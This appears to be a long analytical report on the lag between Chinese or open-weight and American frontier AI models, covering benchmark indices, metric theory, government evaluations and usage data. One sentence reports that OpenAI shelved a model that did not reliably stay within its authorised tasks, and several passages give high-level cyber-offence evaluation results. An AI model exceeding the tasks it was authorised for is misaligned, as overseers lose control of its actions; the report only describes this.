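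In September Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index. It now relies more on test material that developers cannot see in advance, to make the results harder to game, and errors in some answer keys have been corrected. Claude Opus 5, which had scored 63, has 51 on the revised index according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, went from 53 to 39. Although neither model had changed, the gap between them grew from 10 points to 12, and the Chinese model dropped from 84 per cent of the American model's score to 76 per cent. Comparing a gap from August with one from November on this index would therefore mix real movement with a change of method.

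The two indices can also disagree about the top models. When GPT-6.2 Astra caught up with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, it was 3 points behind on Artificial Analysis's.

### Why the same models converge on one metric and diverge on another

Some of these disagreements would remain even if every test were perfect. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the mathematical form of a metric can determine whether developers seem to converge. They compare two developers by *effective compute*, the computing power that goes into training a model multiplied by gains in efficiency. Both start at C₀. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a, because the follower spends less. If P(C) is the score that a model with effective compute C achieves, the gap after t years is

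gap = P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if this gap eventually shrinks to zero for any such pair of growth rates, and "mighty" if it does not. Any metric with a maximum is meek, since both developers approach the same ceiling. A metric without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. (The proof assumes that the metric never falls as compute rises and that its growth is reasonably regular.)

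A score that rises with the logarithm of compute is mighty, because the gap between two developers' scores is proportional to t(log b − log a) and so widens by the same amount every year. Fogelson and colleagues cite research suggesting that the capability scale underlying many benchmarks rises with compute in roughly this way. If so, two developers whose compute grows at different rates would have diverging scores on an index like Epoch's, even as their scores converged on every benchmark in it.

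A practical case is the length of task that a model can finish. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a model has the same chance ε of failing at each one. The longest task it completes half the time then has

n = log(0.5)/log(1 − ε)

steps, which is roughly 0.69/ε when ε is small. In the invented example below, the leader cuts its error rate to a tenth each year and the follower cuts its own to a quarter.

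| Year | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Gap in accuracy per step | Leader's task length | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 7 steps | 3 steps |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 69 steps | 14 steps |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.25% | 1.15 points | 693 steps | 55 steps |

By the third year, someone who checks the work after every step would find the two models nearly equal, while someone who wants to hand over a whole project would find that the leader can take on one more than twelve times as long as the other model can. Both would be right. Votes can also be summarised in two ways. A model's share of wins cannot exceed 100 per cent, which limits the gap it can show between models, but the Bradley-Terry estimate of a model's strength from the same votes has no such limit.

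Kimi K3's standing relative to other models differs widely between two measurements. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 took first place in a ranking by user votes for building web pages, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it solved about 39 per cent, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90. Different strengths probably account for part of this contrast, but a difficult test can also reveal a difference that saturation would hide on an easy one.

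The theorem concerns the long run. Even on a meek metric, the gap usually widens before it narrows, and the narrowing may take many years. The argument also assumes that followers share in the field's progress. A leader that kept its discoveries secret would slow followers down, but they would still converge on meek metrics as long as some progress reached them.

The right kind of metric depends on the danger. Some harms require only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to guide a novice through making a weapon. A follower matters as soon as its model reaches that level, however far ahead the leader is. For these harms, convergence on a bounded test is the relevant evidence, and it points to many actors with dangerous abilities. In a contest between two developers, however, the result depends on which of them is stronger. Fogelson and colleagues note that their framework does not cover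 such contests, where the whole reward may go to whoever is ahead by any margin. A lead too small to matter to a customer could still decide a race to find and exploit the same flaw in a rival's software.

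## Evidence from government tests and from models with restricted access

Votes and benchmark indices share two weaknesses. Developers can see many of the test problems in advance, and outsiders cannot rank a model that a company has not released to them. Government institutes, mainly CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, can partly avoid both problems because they write unpublished tests and developers sometimes let them try models that the public cannot use.

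### Why an unpublished test can show a larger gap

A *held-out* test is one whose problems the evaluator keeps from developers. Published problems can leak into training data, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a leader can solve 60 per cent of a test's problems by its own ability and a follower can solve 45 per cent. If both have also memorised the answers to a random 30 per cent of the problems, they score 72 and 61.5 per cent, and the gap falls from 15 points to 10.5. When both models have memorised the same fraction m of the answers,

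observed gap = (1 − m) × true gap,

so a published test understates the lead even if neither developer has an unfair advantage. If only the follower has memorised answers, it appears slightly ahead, by 61.5 to 60.

Developers tune their models to well-known tests and choose which results to publish. An evaluator that picks its tests before seeing any scores avoids selective publication.

New tests also tend to be harder, so saturation hides less of the difference between models. A larger gap on a held-out test therefore does not prove memorisation.

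### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI ran it on nine tests in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were held out. PortBench, which CAISI wrote, requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a set that only a few outside parties may have seen.

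| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics tests, average | 96% | 94% | 98% |

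CAISI combined the results with a formula like Epoch's, but left out the steepness term and applied it to single tasks instead of whole tests. It weighted each domain equally and put the capabilities on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores imply that Opus 4.6 would succeed 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 per cent. V4 Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

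Nearly all of V4 Pro's deficit against Opus 4.6 comes from the first three tests in the table. Comparing odds of success removes much of the distortion near a test's maximum score. Opus 4.6 had about twice V4 Pro's odds on ARC-AGI-2 and 1.9 times its odds on PortBench, but only 1.3 times its odds on SWE-Bench Verified, a published software test. Memorisation of published tests, or practice on them, could produce this pattern. However, Opus 4.6 also had 1.8 times V4 Pro's odds on the hacking challenges, which CAISI drew from a public training site, so test secrecy cannot explain the whole difference. V4 Pro may be worse at some kinds of work.

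The size of the gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. The three tests on which V4 Pro trailed most carry half the weight in CAISI's scheme, because two of them are the only tests in their domains. V4 Pro is about 5 points behind Opus 4.6 in a plain average of all nine scores, and about 8 points behind when the domains are weighted equally. Neither method is wrong, and the choice between them depends on how much hacking and abstract puzzles should count.

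### Three measurements of the same model

CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own data as showing that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. DeepSeek claimed less in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), writing that the model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, which suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". In an analysis, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged this concession broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

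DeepSeek's scores look like rough parity at first sight. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 tests for which DeepSeek reported both models' scores, and lost many of the others by less than two points. But DeepSeek's list does not include any of the three tests with the largest gaps in CAISI's table.

Even on the same test, SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek and CAISI found different gaps between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. DeepSeek reported 80.6 per cent for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74 and 79. CAISI attributes its generally lower scores on this test to differences in instructions, in the software that lets a model use tools, and in how much text a model may process. DeepSeek used its own software for V4 Pro, whereas CAISI used the same software for every model. Using the same software seems to have lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's.

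In a third measurement, V4 Pro scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index at release, 10 points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models*, 2026).

| Evaluator | Basis | Result for V4 Pro | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Tests it selected | Slightly below GPT-5.4 in reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | Nine tests, two held out | Similar to GPT-5 | 8 months |
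| Artificial Analysis | Its index of April 2026 | 52, against 57 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60 for GPT-5.5 | None given |

DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree over whether the lag is three to six months or eight. Results from Artificial Analysis do not settle this, but they suggest that test difficulty accounts for part of the gap. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), V4 Pro and the two other leading open-weight models scored between 4 and 12 per cent on research-level physics, against 27 per cent for GPT-5.5. On a hard test of programming and computer use, they scored 43 to 46 per cent, against 61 per cent for GPT-5.5.

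Artificial Analysis later gave more weight to held-out problems, which provides a rough test of the effect of secrecy. The April version of V4 Pro scored 45 on the index in its *GPT-5.6 Terra vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* and 31 on a later edition in its *Claude Opus 5 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*. That is a drop of 14 points, compared with 12 for Claude Opus 5 over roughly the same revisions. A wider gap would be expected if V4 Pro had relied more on memorised problems, but the gap grew by only 2 points, and the new tests were harder as well as more secret.

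Differences between tests can be much larger than that. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which uses mostly private test material, while the leader scored 65. The leader had improved in the meantime, but much of the increase in the gap to 28 per cent in less than two months is due to the choice of test. Tom's Hardware also gave an estimate that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. That estimate is weaker evidence than CAISI's estimate of eight months because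 it rests partly on expectations about chip shortages and barriers to distillation.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the lag in cybersecurity

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, which implies an overall lag of about six months. Its developer, Z.ai, had placed its programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, compared with 61 per cent for Opus 4.8.

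CAISI changed its tests after April, so its results are not enough to conclude that China had gained two months since then. It dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 also did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench.

CAISI found a shorter lag in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which had been released four months earlier, in February. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Britain's AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, and let them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but on the networks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months.

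AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. V4 Pro fits this range less well than GLM-5.2 does. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cybersecurity models even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

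AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results or extrapolating them into the future. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, but in April GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2's four-month lag therefore does not mean that followers will match the April models by August.

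Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), but its cyber results were much weaker. UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench's 41 software flaws, K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models reached it for 20 flaws on average. In the simulated network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5.

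These results are preliminary, and the estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models. Averages alone can mislead, however, because an attacker who can afford to keep trying may not need the better model. Price differences make this more likely. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for V4 Pro, so the same money would buy about 45 times as many attempts.

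### CAISI's interest in the result

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in how American AI compares with Chinese AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the agency probably had a political agenda. It contrasted the widening gap CAISI reported with the roughly constant gap in Artificial Analysis's index. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, it also presented their security flaws and censorship as possible risks to American national security, which is unusual in a technical comparison.

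CAISI's published method partly answers this objection. The agency committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not drop those on which V4 Pro did well. It ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check for errors. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, without which scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower. CAISI also published findings unfavourable to American companies. On five of seven tests, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that CAISI judged most comparable on ability and price.

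The method has limits. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and committing to a set of tests does not make the choice of tests neutral. CAISI or its superiors can also decide what to publish and when. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

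The best check on bias is to compare CAISI with evaluators that have different interests. Its lags of eight and six months are close to the average of about half a year in Epoch's data, and on short cyber tasks AISI matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model that CAISI did. AISI is not neutral, because Britain is an American ally, but its headline finding was that the cyber gap had narrowed. The contrast that The Decoder drew between Artificial Analysis's index and CAISI's scale may not be a contradiction, because the index has a maximum score and the scale does not. The same developers could keep a steady distance on the index and move apart on CAISI's scale. If CAISI's interests inflated the lag at all, they probably added a month or two.

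### Models that public comparisons leave out

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows that a leading model can be missing from public rankings. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but CAISI included it when assessing GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview completed 57 per cent of ExploitBench, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. It was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on two of the nine tests and not clearly behind on any. Epoch's table shows OpenAI in the lead until 9 June, but by April Anthropic already had a model at least as good as GPT-5.5 on these tests, so the table may partly reflect which company was willing to release a model first.

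METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026. Claude Fable 5, the first model of the same class that anyone could use, came out on 9 June according to Artificial Analysis, 10 to 14 weeks after this first known outside test. Anthropic's staff presumably had Mythos Preview before METR did, so they had access to a model of this class for at least that long before the public. Fable 5 was a later model, so the interval may include further development as well as waiting.

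This delay is longer than the time for which many models have led Epoch's index, since half of them held first place for about seven weeks or less. Among the top American companies, the order of public releases is thus a poor guide to who is ahead internally. The delay is shorter than the lag of about six months between American and Chinese models, but it can add to it. If each developer keeps a model for some time before releasing it,

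internal lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the public lag is six and a half months, and the leader waits three months before releasing a model while the follower waits two weeks, the internal lag is nine months. If both wait three months, the internal lag is also six and a half months. How long China's developers wait is unknown, so one cannot simply add the American delay to the lag in the tables.

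Some restrictions apply only to part of a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A hacking test of the public version could therefore measure its refusals more than its ability. CAISI and AISI avoid this problem by testing American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. Their results better indicate what OpenAI or Anthropic could do with its own model than what a customer could do with it. For a hostile outsider, the practical gap between the American models and GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 is smaller, because neither of the latter refused to help develop attacks in the governments' tests.

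A company may also decide not to release a finished model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorised tasks. The public learned of this model from a press report, and other companies may have shelved models without anyone reporting it.

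Outsiders cannot tell how strong each developer's best internal model is, how long its staff have been using it, or how much computing power they can devote to it. Government testers see somewhat more, but only the models that developers choose to show them. Open weights let anyone examine the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot have released, but either company may have a better one in training. A public score is therefore a minimum for what its developer can do. If two companies have equal public scores, perhaps neither has a much stronger internal model, or perhaps one is already using a model that the other will need months to match.

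## Evidence on whether near-equal models have the same strengths

Models with equal overall scores may still have different strengths. If those differences amounted to the division of labour that Hanson expected, the argument from near-parity would be the same as the argument from specialization, and would not be a separate reason to expect several powers.

Two models are *substitutes* if a user could switch from one to the other with little loss. Developers are *mutually dependent* if each needs something that only the others supply. Differences in strengths between near-equal models could make their developers mutually dependent, depending on how large the differences are and who relies on them. Hanson's argument for restraint, that a winner who destroyed its suppliers would hurt itself, requires mutual dependence.

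### Why competitors might specialize

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers who compete on a public ranking such as Arena's. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, and a production function, which may differ between developers, turns the investment into capability. Against each rival, a developer's payoff is

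Σₖ wₖ σ(own capability in k − rival's capability in k) − cost of investment,

where wₖ is the weight of category k in the ranking and σ converts a difference in capability into a chance of winning. With several rivals, the developer averages its chances over all of them.

If all developers have the same production function, meaning that they get the same capabilities from the same inputs, there is an equilibrium in which they all build models with the same capability profile. In an equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing only its own choices. If the equilibrium is stable, small differences in production functions lead to small differences in profile. Profiles also differ if improving a given capability costs some developers more than others over the long term. For example, a company with many programmers among its customers might get more coding ability for the same money.

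Raman and colleagues illustrate this with two developers, A and B, and two equally weighted categories, such as coding and science. A is strong in coding and B in science. A developer that invests x units in its strong category gains ln(1 + x) of capability, and the same investment in its weak category yields a quarter as much. Each unit costs 1/18, on a scale where winning every contest is worth 1.

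In equilibrium each developer invests one unit in its strong category and nothing in the other. A then has a coding capability of ln 2 and B has zero, so A wins two thirds of the coding contests. A little more coding would earn A

1/2 (category weight) × 2/9 (slope of σ) × 1/2 (extra capability per unit) = 1/18,

which only just covers its cost. A first step into science would earn 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/36, or half its cost, so A stays out. The same holds for B with the categories reversed.

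Each developer wins two thirds of the contests in one category, one third in the other and half overall. Each has a 120-point Elo lead in its stronger category, but a ranking based on all the votes would show a tie, so complete specialization can look exactly like near-parity.

The example also shows roughly how hard a rival is to replace. To match one unit of B's investment in science, A would have to invest 15. It would need 3 units if it were half as productive as B in science, and about 1.2 if it were 90 per cent as productive, so a rival is hard to replace only when the difference in productivity is large.

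Even at 15 units, A does not depend on B. In the payoff, a rival's capability only reduces a developer's own chance of winning, so A would gain if B became weaker. Customers who need both coding and science would lose, but A has no reason of its own to protect B. The developers in this model specialize like competing shops, whereas Hanson had in mind firms that supply one another.

Different companies can also build similar models. In a second example, two developers have very different production functions and spend on different inputs, but their models have almost identical capability profiles. The ranking gives 65 per cent of the weight to one category, and each developer does well in it in its own way. Similar models are therefore weak evidence that their developers work in the same way.

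### When followers catch up

Raman and colleagues prove that every gap shrinks to zero if two conditions hold. Returns must diminish, so that further investment eventually adds almost nothing to anyone's capability. Improvements must also go where the gaps are, and make up at least a fixed share of the remaining distance in each period. They show that this second condition holds if

- a developer that trails in a capability can still improve it, at a rate tied to the size of its gap,
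- every category counts in the ranking, and
- the cost of investing more does not climb too steeply.

The first of these conditions is demanding because it requires every kind of investment to help every lagging capability. It fails in the coding and science example, where money spent on coding adds nothing to science. When the conditions hold, the gaps close in every category, so the models end up with the same strengths. In this theory, equal models with different strengths are either temporary or a case that the proof does not cover.

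The proof also relies on progress slowing nearly to a halt. This happens in the model because developers face diminishing returns and never spend more than a fixed amount per period, since none can win more than all its contests. Real developers have been spending more each year, and the record score on Epoch's index has risen faster since late 2024 than before. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to whether followers would keep up with a leader whose progress was accelerating.

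### Strengths and weaknesses in Arena's categories

Arena publishes separate ratings for different kinds of request. Raman and colleagues collected ratings of 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. They analysed eight of 28 categories: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations, and English.

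For each date, the analysis took every developer's highest-rated model and compared its score in each category with the score expected from its overall strength and the category's general level. For example, if a model averages 1,500 and models generally score 10 points higher in coding than elsewhere, its expected coding score is 1,510. If it actually scores 1,518, it has a relative strength of 8 points in coding.

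Most of these relative strengths fluctuated around zero, but in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the sign was the same in every quarter. For example, Anthropic was always relatively weak in English, and the Canadian company Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing. Chance can hardly explain 29 such combinations. The data span about eleven quarters, and if each quarter's sign were an independent coin toss, probably none of the 104 combinations would keep the same sign throughout. The quarters are not independent, since a company may keep the same best model for several of them, but even five independent tosses would produce only six or seven such combinations on average.

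Some developers had similar strengths. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic did relatively well on instruction following and longer queries, while IBM and Microsoft did relatively well on mathematics.

Raman and colleagues found little evidence of a profile common to all developers. The average similarity between pairs was −0.048 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.051 when they shuffled the developers at random. This is weaker evidence of diversity than it seems, because their method first subtracts whatever the models have in common. If all the models had been nearly identical, only small random differences would have remained, and their average similarity would also have been close to the shuffled figure.

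The size of the differences is more informative. It grew and then shrank, both among the 14 developers present in every quarter and among all developers, including newcomers. Developers' strengths have therefore recently become more similar, though some old advantages persist.

One possible reason is that developers repair their weaknesses. Raman and colleagues looked at 106 times that one of 12 developers replaced its best model, and compared the improvement in each category with the old model's distance from its best rival. When that distance was 10 points larger, the improvement was 4.8 points larger. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and stronger in 2026 than in 2025.

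Noise can produce part of such a pattern. If unlucky votes make the old model's score too low, both its gap and the next model's improvement look too large. To estimate this effect, Raman and colleagues randomly split 116,257 Arena contests into halves and compared the two sets of ratings. Noise alone produced about 1 point of apparent improvement for every 10 points of gap, far less than 4.8. Those contests came from only four months of 2025 and covered three of the eight categories.

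The figure of 4.8 shows only that a developer tends to recover when it lags by more than usual, because the calculation compares each developer with its own average in the same category. A developer could recover this way every time and still keep its usual lag. Such comparisons also tend to exaggerate recovery when each developer has few releases, here about nine on average, because even a score that drifts at random often seems to return to its average over a short series.

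It is also unclear whether rivals drive the improvement. When Raman and colleagues controlled for the old model's performance, a stronger rival did not predict a better new model. Developers may instead be working on their own models' weaknesses.

The overall gaps narrowed at the same time. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage, averaged over the categories, fell by 53 per cent against the 10th-ranked model, 61 per cent against the 20th and 66 per cent against the 50th. Some of this narrowing could be due to companies listing several versions of one model, but the number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also rose to 2.4 times its earlier level.

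Raman and colleagues warn that none of these results shows what caused the convergence. Rankings may lead developers to pursue the same goals, but competition and model development change together, and the data cannot separate their effects. They add that users may not notice differences in category scores.

### What people use

If models were perfect substitutes and had the same price, users would have no reason to prefer one over another. OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models, provides some evidence on how users choose. Raman and colleagues analysed 620 days of its traffic, from January 2025 to September 2026, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They could match models accounting for 71 per cent of the tokens to Arena's ratings.

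Models within 150 Elo points of the leader received 70 per cent of the tokens. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation counts all unmatched models as further behind. A model with a 150-point lead wins about 70 per cent of votes, so most users chose models that were good but not necessarily the best.

Usage also became more dispersed. Raman and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Two developers with half the market each give an effective number of 2. Four developers with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give only 1.9, because one of them has most of the market. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers on OpenRouter grew to 2.7 times its initial value, and the effective number of models grew to 2.4 times its initial value.

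Users may spread their requests across models because each model is best at something, or because the models are so alike that price decides. Using earlier OpenRouter data, Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that some new models mainly took users from competitors while others mainly attracted new users, and that many apps used several models at once. These findings only partly separate the two explanations, because a model that brings in new users must offer something its rivals do not, but that could be a particular strength or just a lower price.

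An app might use two models because it needs both, because it sends easy requests to the cheaper one, or because it keeps the second as a backup. In the backup case, the two models are substitutes.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. Someone who wants only one company's model can go to that company directly, so a marketplace probably attracts people who like to mix or switch. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic, nevertheless describes that traffic as a representative cross-section of how people use language models. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that OpenRouter carries only part of all usage and that some of its traffic goes to models selected automatically rather than by a person.

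### Do companies lean towards reasoning or coding?

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, looks for lasting differences in benchmark scores instead of votes. Amin took 34 models from ten developers and compared their results on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, and GPQA Diamond, the science test. The two scores rose together, with a correlation of 0.72, along the line

expected GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4.

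A model above the line leans towards reasoning, and one below it leans towards coding. Google's models leaned towards reasoning by 5.5 points on average, and Anthropic's towards coding by 6.9. Amin also reports that the direction can change among one company's models. DeepSeek appears to move from reasoning (+11.2) to coding (−4.7) over four releases, and Anthropic to swing between the two, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −13.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 at +3.5.

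Several of the scores behind these swings conflict with the developers' own reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a GPQA score of 89.9, while Amin lists 74.1. Amin uses 75.9 for DeepSeek-V3, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives that as its score on a different test, MMLU-Pro, and gives 59.1 for GPQA. The next table recalculates the lean from the developers' figures on both tests, taking those for V3.2 from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

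| Model | GPQA score in Amin | GPQA score from developer | Lean in Amin | Recalculated lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.9 | 59.1 | +8.0 | −8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.9 | 82.4 | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1 | 89.9 | −13.1 | +2.7 |

On these figures DeepSeek moved away from coding between V3 and V3.2, the opposite of the reversal that Amin describes. The starting point of +11.2, for the older DeepSeek-V2.5, probably has the same error, since the score behind it also matches an MMLU-Pro result. Anthropic's latest swing disappears too. Its order was wrong in any case, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, the supposed recovery, before Sonnet 4.6. With this one correction, Anthropic's average lean falls from −6.9 to −4.7, within the range that Amin calls balanced. (The line itself would also shift a little if someone fitted it again to corrected scores.)

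Google's lean looks better supported. All four models in its average lie between 4 and 7 points above the line, and Anthropic lists the same two scores for Gemini 3 Pro that Amin used. The lean also fits the relative weakness in coding that Raman and colleagues found for Google. But it is small. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 7.8 points higher on GPQA when it was given more computing time for reasoning, so a single model's lean can change by more than Google's average lean without retraining.

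### Substitutes or mutually dependent systems

There is real evidence for specialization. Some relative strengths lasted for two and a half years of intense competition, and many app developers pay for more than one model. Models' scores on particular tests can also differ much more than their overall scores suggest. Anthropic compared its best model of February 2026 with Google's and OpenAI's on tests that included the following.

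| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Questions with images (MMMU-Pro, no tools) | 74% | 81% | 80% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 69% | 31% | 54% |
| Finding details in very long texts (MRCR v2) | 93% | 45% | 64% |
| Finding the cause of software failures (OpenRCA) | 35% | 13% | 19% |

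Customers with very long documents would have had good reason to choose Anthropic, and those with many images would have had good reason to choose Google. Gemini 3 Pro was the oldest of the three models, so a later release cannot explain its lead on images. Averaging over broad categories like Arena's may also hide narrower strengths, such as in one branch of medicine or law.

One reason to think near-equal models are substitutes is that models good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* finds a median correlation of 0.73 between the model rankings on 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large general factor in the scores and a much smaller second factor of borderline significance. Models that score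 high on the second factor are good at carrying out tasks with tools but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. These results partly reflect newer models beating older ones at nearly everything, so they overstate how similar two models of the same date are. They still show that developers rarely improve one kind of ability without improving the others.

Large differences can also disappear quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 11 per cent on the long-text test in the table, far below Gemini 3 Pro. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, released about five months later, scored 90 per cent, twice Gemini's result. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored only 38 per cent on the abstract puzzles, below GPT-5.2. Gaps like these were temporary, as the models were developing similar abilities. Anthropic closed them by building a better model of its own, whereas a firm in Hanson's economy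 would have to buy the missing ability from a competitor.

The differences are real, but they look like small variations among substitutes. They give customers a reason to keep several suppliers, and an app may well depend on a model that suits it unusually well. None of this evidence shows an AI developer depending on a rival's model for something it could not soon build itself. If OpenAI's models disappeared, many of its customers would have to adapt, but Google and Anthropic would mostly gain customers. The argument from near-parity is therefore separate from the argument from specialization, and it cannot rely on the protection that mutual dependence would give.

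## Evidence on why followers have kept up

Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind the American leaders while using far less computing power. Whether near-parity will last depends on how they managed this. Followers may have made the same discoveries independently, read about them, hired people who knew them, or learned from a rival's success that something was possible. They may also have trained on the rival's outputs, or had enough money and chips that their other handicaps mattered little. Some of these causes would persist if the leading developers became secretive, while others would stop almost at once.

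### A tenfold gap in computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to weigh these causes. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. A developer with less computing power can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer users.

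Epoch AI considers three ways a follower can make up for this: discovering better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or using the leaders' models to produce training data. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leaders. For example, a tenfold gap stays tenfold if a new method makes everyone's training twice as efficient.

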